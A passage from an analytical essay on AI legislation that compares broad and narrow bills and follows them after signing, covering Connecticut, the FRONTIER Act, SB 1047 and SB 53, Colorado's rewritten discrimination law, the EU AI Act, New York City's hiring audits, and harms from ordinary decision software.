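Meanwhile the bill grew from 37 sections to 39. It kept its many purposes but required less of the firms under several of them, much as the sponsor in the example lightens the hiring duties instead of dropping the chapter. This probably made the bill easier for Lamont to accept, though it is hard to know which change mattered most to him. His spokesperson praised it for providing "helpful clarity" and promoting user safety "in specific use cases," which would not have described a general duty of care.

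Public concern about chatbots may have helped too. During the debate, Senator Saud Anwar cited a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. A package can benefit from a single chapter that legislators don't want to be seen opposing, even if most legislators have never thought about the other chapters.

Maroney gave a more mundane reason for combining the measures. Time was short, he said, so "we're trying to combine where we can." Near the end of its session, a legislature can lack the time to debate every bill that has the votes to pass, and a package needs only one debate. However, members then have less time to understand what they are voting on. Senator Rob Sampson complained that he had just received the bill, and that it was perhaps the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours. The senior Republican on Maroney's committee spent roughly the first hour of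 debate asking him to explain the sections one by one. Another Republican, Henri Martin, suggested doing less and keeping it simple.

These objections to the process are reasonable, and they are relevant to Klein's claim that officials deny trade-offs, since legislators who have just received a 64-page bill have little chance to weigh them. But the objections didn't lose the bill many votes, since the vote was 32–4.

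### Taking the Great American AI Act apart

Obernolte has tried both strategies in Congress. Earlier in 2026, he and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. It combined more than 20 existing proposals and recommendations into six titles, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers introduce consolidated AI bill package*. They chose measures that both parties already supported and said the package would turn scattered work into a coherent strategy.

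The Great American AI Act, the larger draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, was a riskier package. Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, with four other House members from both parties. Besides duties for frontier developers, it covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and the effects of AI on jobs. It also contained a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

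That ban drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it, Broadband Breakfast reports. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) also lists labor groups among the critics, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry groups too.

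A package can lose supporters like Steinhauser, who wanted the frontier duties but rejected the clause meant to win over people who worry about conflicting state rules. The draft also brought in a dispute from outside AI by proposing to extend a 2015 cyber threat information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035. Congress had stalled over renewing that law, partly because some members object to the federal cybersecurity agency.

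A broad bill in the House may also have to clear several committees before it reaches a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the draft might have gone to as many as eight. Suppose each committee has an 80 percent chance of approving its part of a bill, and the committees decide independently. A bill that needs two committees then has a 64 percent chance of clearing both, while one that needs eight has a 17 percent chance of clearing them all. Real committees aren't independent, and House leaders can bypass a slow one, so the true gap is likely smaller. But each additional committee can still stall a bill that most of the House would vote for.

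The authors therefore pursued the subjects separately. Accounts differ on how many bills this produced. Saxena reports that the authors split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee with jurisdiction over it, but also that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. These claims can't both be right if the FRONTIER Act was one of the 11, because it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

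The July date is also doubtful. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) lists three bills for a July 21 session, the first about earthquake hazards. The committee approved a much larger group on June 25, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes ten AI and data center bills. Those ten and the FRONTIER Act would make 11, which may be where the number comes from.

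The word "split" is a little misleading. Roll Call's June report presents the committee's bills as moving alongside the draft, which would have combined two of them with preemption and frontier rules. So at least some of the pieces were moving on their own before the FRONTIER Act appeared in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes that act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader one.

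The smaller bills did well in committee. A bill to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, passed unanimously. Another, to make a shared research computing program permanent, passed 29–0. Two of the others drew one opponent each. But these were mostly easy bills to support. They fund training, support research or create voluntary standards, and none of the ten, as Roll Call describes them, requires AI developers to do something like write a safety framework. Their success confirms that members of both parties like AI research.

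Moving the testing center into a separate bill also reduced its proposed funding. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, or about $100 million a year. The separate bill authorizes $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored more money but wanted to settle the amount later, in a way that wouldn't endanger the bill.

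Keeping a bill narrow can also take pressure. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted a bill about measuring data centers' energy and water use to cover their effects on nearby communities as well. She said the Republican majority threatened to pull the bill if she offered the amendment, so she didn't. Her addition was closely related to the bill's subject, unlike the state-law moratorium in the budget.

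The most contested part of the draft, preemption of state law, stayed with the frontier rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, though it leaves state rules protecting minors in place. Splitting the draft removed the classroom and workforce provisions, which had few determined opponents, but kept the preemption clause despite the determined opposition to it. This makes sense if Republicans will support federal safety duties only in exchange for preemption. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had also backed the draft, promoted the new bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) as a targeted measure for a handful of companies.

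By September 17, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow," hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and said the pieces could be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December. That approach would first use separate bills to get through the committees, then a package to save time on the floor.

The November elections made that plan less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan may now prefer to wait, and Obernolte had not agreed to her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The rewrite should appeal to the safety groups that opposed the draft, but it offers less to Republicans who want one national rule. Democrats will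 still need some of those Republicans, because 56 senators can't end a filibuster and Trump can veto the bill.

Committee boundaries will also remain a problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, which could consider a broad bill in one place. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against the panel to protect their jurisdictions.

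### Narrow bills also fail

An AI bill can fail even with few extra purposes, as California's SB 1047 did. Apart from its computing cluster, it dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models. In his veto message, he wrote that this focus could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

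Taken at face value, these objections call for a broader law, closer to Colorado's or the EU's. But governors choose which reasons to give publicly in a veto message, and large AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill. It is also doubtful that the bill's narrow focus was decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses small models and sensitive data no more than SB 1047 did. SB 53's much lighter requirements seem to better explain his change of mind.

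Newsom had also signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, by his office's count, many of them on a single subject such as election deepfakes or performers' digital likenesses. A legislature can pursue many purposes through many small bills. The governor can then reject one without losing the rest, which makes it easier for him to veto the bill with the most powerful opponents.

In Utah, HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill went no further, even though it included a child protection plan and child safety is about as popular as a second purpose can be.

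Vote trading only works with someone who is willing to trade. Lamont wanted a sandbox and child-safety rules, and Maroney could offer him both. Adding or removing a chapter wouldn't win over an opponent who calls a bill unfixable. Fiefia's bill doesn't appear to have hurt him with voters. He ran against a sitting Republican senator in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent, though other issues may have decided the race.

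In all three of these state failures, the decisive opposition seems to have come from a governor or the White House rather than from a majority of legislators. Adding another popular provision to SB 1047 or SB 2 might have won votes the bill didn't need. It helps a sponsor in that position to know what the governor wants, which can be another purpose, a lighter duty or both.

### Does breadth predict passage?

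A handful of cases can show that broad and narrow bills both pass and fail, but not which kind passes more often, and the cases people remember are likely to be unusual. Answering the question properly would require comparing hundreds of bills, with each one's purposes counted the same way.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, has the largest relevant collection of bills. It covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C. The researchers used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, to identify 12 topics and estimate how strongly each bill belonged to each one. They kept every match of at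 least 25 percent, so a bill could have several topics, and then grouped the topics into seven clusters, such as health, education, and synthetic content.

A rough estimate from the cluster totals suggests that most AI bills have one main theme. The seven clusters contain 2,166 entries, but only 1,759 bills had a strong enough match to appear in any of them. Even if each of the 407 extra entries belonged to a different bill, only 23 percent of these bills would fall into two or more clusters.

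But the measure misses a lot of breadth. A law like Colorado's could fall entirely within the cluster for consumer protection and system regulation, even though it applies to banks, hospitals and landlords. For the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, the researchers kept only the passages around AI keywords, on average 23 percent of the text. They also excluded about 89 budget bills because those cover so many subjects. These choices made sense for finding themes in AI legislation, but they remove many of the packages most needed to study breadth.

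The study's main findings concern themes, copied language and legal definitions, and don't include a comparison of passage rates. No study appears to test whether broader AI bills are more or less likely to become law. Claims that breadth dooms such bills, or that only a broad coalition can pass them, are currently based on examples.

Someone could attempt the test with existing data. Pham and colleagues drew on records that include the main events in each bill's history, and AGORA, the public database that holds SB 53's text, labels AI laws and bills by subject. But a simple comparison would mislead because roughly 30 percent of the 1,804 bills focus on setting up task forces. These are usually cheap and uncontroversial, so including them could make narrow bills look successful for reasons unrelated to regulation. A fairer test would compare only bills that impose duties on companies, within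 the same state and session.

Timing could mislead in the opposite direction. Maroney combined Connecticut's measures late in the session, when he and his colleagues were trying to get something passed. If sponsors tend to build packages when a bill's prospects are already good, broad bills will pass more often even if their breadth doesn't help.

A bill can also be counted as a failure even though its proposals moved into another bill. Connecticut's SB 86 and House Bill 5037 could be recorded as two narrow bills that died, although Maroney put their proposals into SB 5. This happens often enough in Congress to affect counts of which bills succeed. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson traced bills that became law as parts of other bills, and found that more Senate bills were enacted inside House laws than became law on their own.

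A better study would therefore follow individual provisions instead of whole bills. Pham and colleagues found copies of model legislation by comparing texts sentence by sentence and flagging any bill with at least ten close matches. Researchers could use the same method to find out how many proposals on hiring, chatbots or frontier models eventually became law, and whether they passed alone or as part of a package.

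## What happens to broad and narrow duties after a law is signed?

Colorado's general-duty AI law never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, legislators postponed it in 2025, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a law that no longer requires companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 act would still count as a success in a tally of enacted bills. New York also weakened its frontier AI law between passage and its effective date, so a comparison of broad and narrow laws needs to follow both kinds after they are signed.

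### Two years of revision in Colorado

The 2024 bill passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22, and Polis signed it with a letter of reservations, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). He objected to its "complex compliance regime" and to states regulating AI one at a time. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because it wouldn't take effect until February 2026, which left time to improve it.

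His worry about states acting separately had some basis. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut's James Maroney on identical bills that other states could copy. When Governor Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's version, Rodriguez went ahead with his bill alone.

Critics wanted to change the law in opposite directions. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called many of the requirements vague and feared that applicants would appeal simply because they had been rejected. The attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the small-business exemption was far too broad. Workday, a large seller of hiring software, congratulated Polis on the law.

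In June 2024, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser listed the changes they wanted to consider, including regulating the developers of high-risk systems instead of the smaller businesses that deploy them. A working group of 26, including lobbyists and four legislators, worked on the problem for the rest of the year, and its final report recorded more disagreement than agreement, according to Colorado Politics' *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, about ten days before the 2025 session ended, but it died on the last day.

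The legislature tried again that August, in a special session Polis had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Negotiators seemed to have a deal on a Sunday night. By Monday morning it was collapsing over who should pay when software discriminates, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The deal would have made developers and deployers jointly liable. If a hospital's hiring software discriminated against job applicants, the company that developed it could have had to share the cost, even though it had never dealt with those applicants.

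Rodriguez said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together and that big technology companies had refused the liability. His account omits opposition from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which called the clause "harmful," according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). Rodriguez then cut his bill to a single provision, moving the start date to June 30, 2026. It passed 29–3 and 48–14, and all but two of the no votes came from Democrats, a group of whom opposed the delay, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

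Polis appointed a second working group in October 2025. Unlike the first, it had 19 voting members, no legislators or lobbyists, and a professional facilitator. This group did reach an agreement, and its members pleaded with the legislature not to alter the main points, according to Klamann's Denver Post report, *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*. Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026. He described it as a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with." The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

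While the group's work was moving toward a bill, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the old law in court. It sued on April 9, mainly on free-speech grounds, and also argued that "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague to be constitutional. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

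In a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it (quoted in StateScoop, 2026). A magistrate judge then barred penalties for conduct occurring up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

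### What Colorado removed and what it kept

The table compares the two laws. The right-hand column follows the signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management program | Deployers, with an exemption for many small ones | Removed |
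| Yearly impact assessment | Deployers, with the same exemption | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the software's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; data details on request |
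| Correction of wrong data | Deployers | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Developers must still give deployers documentation, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years.

The replacement law exempts health-care providers from most of its duties, but not when they hire. The hospital that ranks job applicants with software that marks down career breaks must therefore tell a rejected applicant what part the software played and, on request, let her correct wrong data. She can correct a mistaken employment date but not her low score, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. If she asks for human review and the hospital can reasonably provide it, the reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence, have the power to overrule the decision, and not simply default to the software's output.

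That might help one applicant, but the hospital no longer has to check whether the program marks down everyone who took time off to raise children. Older state law still prohibits discrimination, and the replacement clarifies who pays for it. Courts must divide fault between the software company and the hospital according to their responsibility, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The act does not create new joint liability, the demand that had broken the 2025 deal.

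According to the everything-bagel complaint, secondary goals will slow or defeat the main one. In Colorado the main goal was preventing discrimination, and the duties written for it disappeared, while secondary duties such as notices and corrections survived. The original act failed in its main purpose, but nothing in this history suggests that the notices were responsible. Opponents objected directly to the duty of care and the liability.

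The replacement also has no small-business exemption, as Alston & Bird's comparison of the two laws notes. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the old exemption covered only duties that the new law imposes on no one. A 30-person firm that screens applicants with software would have had to provide notices and appeals under the old law too. Dropping the exemption mostly abandons the idea of shifting the burden from deployers to developers, since the new law places most of its key obligations on deployers.

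The replacement is broader than the original in a few ways. According to Byte Back (2026), it has a separate test for software that sets individual prices or terms, and it protects people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

The new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and actually affects the outcome. This test is stricter than the 2024 act's. But if a manager rejects an applicant after reading the program's low ranking of her, he may have reached the same view from her résumé, and the rejection alone doesn't show whether the ranking affected his decision.

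Weiser's office asked the public which of two standards to adopt for deciding when a factor is minimal. Under the stricter one, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the state would presume that the software influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the decision agreed with it. An employer could rebut this by showing that the manager had recorded an independent judgment first. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at the October 26 hearing still disagreed about cases in which the software and the human reach the same result. The rewritten law thus replaced one disputed term with another, but a company that misreads the new term now risks failing to give a notice rather than breaching a general duty of care.

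Business groups kept objecting after the law was narrowed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. He also wanted the state to estimate the cost of compliance. The state had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. His complaint that this promise isn't binding is reasonable, particularly when the final rules arrive weeks before the law takes effect.

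The Colorado Department of Law adopted the rules in late November 2026. They bring loan servicing and debt collection within the law, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. State and local governments, however, appear to be exempt. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the department says the act doesn't apply to governments. If a state agency's software wrongly refuses someone benefits, that person may therefore get none of the new rights unless the agency chooses to grant them.

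The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement could come later. Klamann wrote at the signing that the rewrite appeared to make xAI's lawsuit moot. The legislature removed much of what xAI had attacked, but the court's order still applies. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction, and Weiser's office can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on such a request. The company may decide not to file.

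Even then, enforcement will probably be light. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require less than half of one additional employee's time. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally offer a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly.

### The EU's two timetables

The European Union has both kinds of duty in one statute, so they can be compared more closely there than across two American states with different governors. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, the part most like Colorado's 2024 law, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for general-purpose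 models, which include the part most like California's SB 53, kept their original schedule. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

So the duties that apply to thousands of firms were delayed, while those that apply to a small number of model developers were not. But the two groups also differed in whether they had guidance to follow. The technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, which the Commission gave as a main reason for the delay. Model developers already had a code of practice, which independent experts had drafted by July 2025.

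These two explanations may be connected. A group of experts can write one code for a few similar companies in about a year. Standards for the high-risk rules have to work for hiring software, border control and medical devices, which already fall under different rules. That variety could have delayed the standards even if no company lobbied for a delay.

The general-purpose rules also deal with copyright and training data, so they aren't a purely narrow law either. Those additions didn't stop the Commission's powers from starting on time.

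The amending law, which legislators promoted as a simplification, also added a purpose to the AI Act. Starting on December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Because the ban covers only a few abusive products, it creates little work for nearly everyone. A hospital that buys hiring software, for example, has no extra assessment or paperwork to complete. Even with the added purpose, the work facing most companies in the next year went down.

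### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough to measure compliance, unlike Colorado's law and Europe's high-risk rules. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission a yearly audit comparing how the tools treat applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also publish a summary and notify applicants who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines from $500 to $1,500.

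Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues tested compliance with the law in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices from 13.

The 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer that uses no such tool owes no audit, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so outsiders can't tell an employer that decided its tool doesn't from one that ignores the law. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem. Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because an audit that shows a disparity could help a rejected applicant sue.

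A state audit later found that the city had made little effort to find violations. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's help line, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

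Local Law 144 has one aim and applies to one kind of decision, so too many purposes can't explain its results. But it covers a great many employers and relies on each of them to decide whether it applies, as does Colorado's replacement law. A Colorado employer will be the first to decide whether software "materially influenced" a rejection, and an applicant who gets no notice will usually have no reason to complain. Colorado's record-keeping rule gives investigators more to work with than New York City's investigators had, but it will help only if someone has time to read the records.

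### The frontier laws

Narrow laws lose duties after passage too. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and, according to her signing announcement, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million respectively.

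The final act still requires more than SB 53 in some areas, such as faster incident reports. Even so, a narrow law that affects only a handful of companies lost its strongest duty more than nine months before it was due to take effect.

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and there is little evidence so far. Large developers have published the required frameworks, including Anthropic, which released one in December 2025. Compliance has been better than in New York City, but this was an easier test. The leading developers were already publishing similar documents voluntarily, and the law covers so few companies that any journalist can check whether one has failed to publish.

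It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the company's framework called for extra safeguards against such a model acting on its own aims. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

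The accusation does not prove a violation, but the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written itself. This shows how vagueness can enter a law that lets companies draft their own duties. If the state interprets such sentences strictly, companies will probably write looser ones.

The number of reported incidents is not public yet. The statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized totals every year beginning in January 2027, and the attorney general to do the same for whistleblower reports. Low totals would be hard to interpret, because most kinds of incident are reportable only after someone has been hurt.

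### Rival explanations

Lobbying mattered in Colorado. State Senator Julie Gonzales complained on the Senate floor about how intense it was, and the liability clause that technology companies opposed never became law. But companies also lobbied hard against SB 1047, a narrow bill, so lobbying can't by itself explain why a broad law would fare worse. The range of lobbyists may matter more than their intensity. Colorado's critics included banks, schools and ordinary employers as well as software firms. In May 2024, AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, joined a letter to Polis from organizations that claimed to represent thousands of companies (AFSA 2024).

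xAI's lawsuit came too late to have started the revision, because Colorado's officials had already been seeking changes for almost two years and the second working group had been meeting for months. The suit could still have influenced the final text or discouraged anyone from holding out for the old law, whose enforcement a court had just suspended. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the rewrite drops the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked.

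Federal pressure can't fully explain the effort to replace Colorado's act, because Polis had already asked for changes in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the act as burdensome, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort partly to such pressure. But Polis also supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), so Washington was pushing him in a direction he already favored. The White House opposed Utah's frontier bill as well, which suggests that a narrow purpose does little to protect a bill from such opposition.

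Vagueness is a more plausible explanation, since both the technology association and xAI made it central to their objections. A company can't easily budget for "reasonable care" when no court has said what it means for hiring software. But the new law, which passed almost unanimously, also uses a vague term, "materially influence." Companies seem able to tolerate an unclear test for when they must send a notice, but an unclear test for when they have failed to prevent discrimination is much more threatening.

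The Colorado record is consistent with an explanation based on the number and variety of affected firms. When legislators postponed the act in 2025, education officials welcomed the delay alongside business and technology groups, according to Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025). The replacement has separate provisions for insurers, lenders, schools, health-care providers and makers of medical devices. Most of these provisions let a firm satisfy the act through rules it already follows. Some prevent pointless duplication, while others exempt doctors and hospitals from most of the act. Each of these industries had a reason to ask for special treatment only because one set of duties covered them all. The different European timetables also support this explanation, though the missing standards make that evidence less certain.

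New York's RAISE Act doesn't fit this pattern, because it covered so few companies. Like Colorado's 2024 act, it imposed a duty to meet a standard of conduct. Colorado required companies to take reasonable care, and New York prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Both states removed that standard before it applied to anyone and kept duties to disclose, as California had done when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53. In these three states, the strength of a duty predicts what happened to it better than the number of purposes in the law does. But three states are a small sample, and their officials watched and copied one another, so this evidence is closer to one case than to three independent ones.

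## What goes unprotected when bias, labor and privacy duties are left out?

A frontier law does little for someone who loses a job, an apartment or a benefit because of ordinary software. The software that decides these cases often uses far too little computing power for frontier laws to apply. Its mistakes affect one person at a time, so they never amount to the single large incident that those laws define as a catastrophe. The strongest argument for broader laws is that such mistakes have already harmed a great many people.

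### Harm from ordinary software

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. One of its methods averaged a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who had earned it all before being laid off could appear to have worked while claiming benefits. The system sent suspects an online questionnaire and automatically found them guilty if they didn't answer within ten days. Many had stopped checking their accounts because they no longer claimed benefits. The state demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed amount and took money from wages and tax refunds.

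The agency later reviewed its cases. Software alone had made 40,195 of the fraud findings, and 85 percent of those were wrong, according to Robert Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum. Employees had some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44 percent error rate is still terrible.

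A law that covers bias, labor and privacy can still leave people unprotected if it excludes the systems or users involved. MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, so even a broad law could miss it if the law covered only software that learns from data. Colorado's replacement law would probably not have helped either, since the state says the law doesn't apply to government agencies.

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, and the building required 443. She and other applicants sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and ignored the value of vouchers, and so disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic tenants. In 2023 a federal judge allowed their housing discrimination claims to proceed. SafeRent settled before trial in 2024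 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an outside expert validated the score. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of programming its job application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The commission said this affected more than 200 qualified applicants. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. The case came to light because a rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later birth date and got an interview.

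### What older laws already cover

All three cases ended in payments under laws that don't mention AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring and the Fair Housing Act covers renting. Both allow people to challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. A separate law prohibits age discrimination in employment. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. A landlord who turns someone down because of a screening company's report must say so, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report.

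The missing protection is often a way to find out that software was involved. Louis knew that an outside company had screened her, but a hospital that rejects an applicant using its own ranking software may tell her only that it chose someone else. Few people would think to test the software by reapplying with a false birth date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that credit-reporting law could cover scores that outside companies give to job candidates, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so an applicant's right to see the data behind a score depends mainly on where she lives.

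Lawsuits are also slow. Michigan claimants sued in 2015, but the state's supreme court didn't decide until 2022 that they could seek damages from the state. The state later settled for $20 million, less than $500 for each false finding. Federal enforcement has also become less certain, because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination. People can still sue privately, but they first have to suspect that they were discriminated against.

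Discrimination by software is already illegal. The case for adding bias duties to AI law is that existing law lacks a duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains and a duty to tell people enough to complain. Colorado's 2024 act had both duties, and its replacement kept only the second.

### Do present and future harms have the same causes?

Supporters of broad laws also argue that current harms and future catastrophes have common causes. A company that sells hiring software and a company that trains a frontier model can both save money by testing less, and both may lose customers if they publish bad results. Outsiders can't easily check either company. If weak testing and secrecy cause both kinds of harm, one set of duties might reduce both.

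Some academic work supports the idea that near-term and catastrophic AI risks are connected. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes ways existing systems could add to dangers that threaten humanity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a commentary on critics who wanted to stop discussing AI doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. But a connection between two harms doesn't mean that the same duty will prevent both, so each duty has to be checked separately.

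| Duty | Helps against biased or mistaken decisions? | Helps against catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting employees who report dangers | Yes, if the protection covers ordinary harms | Yes |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, if the definition includes harm to individuals | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes, by comparing results for different groups | Yes, by looking for dangerous abilities |
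| Outside audits | Yes, usually with data from the deployer | Yes, with access to the developer's models and records |
| Notice, correction and appeal for individuals | Yes | Almost none |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Very little | Yes |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | Occasionally | Yes |

Whistleblower protection is the best candidate for a duty that covers both catastrophic risk and harms such as bias. Extending SB 53's narrow protection to an engineer who finds that a model misjudges women's job applications would require a longer definition but almost no new procedures. A company could use the same anonymous channel for both kinds of report.

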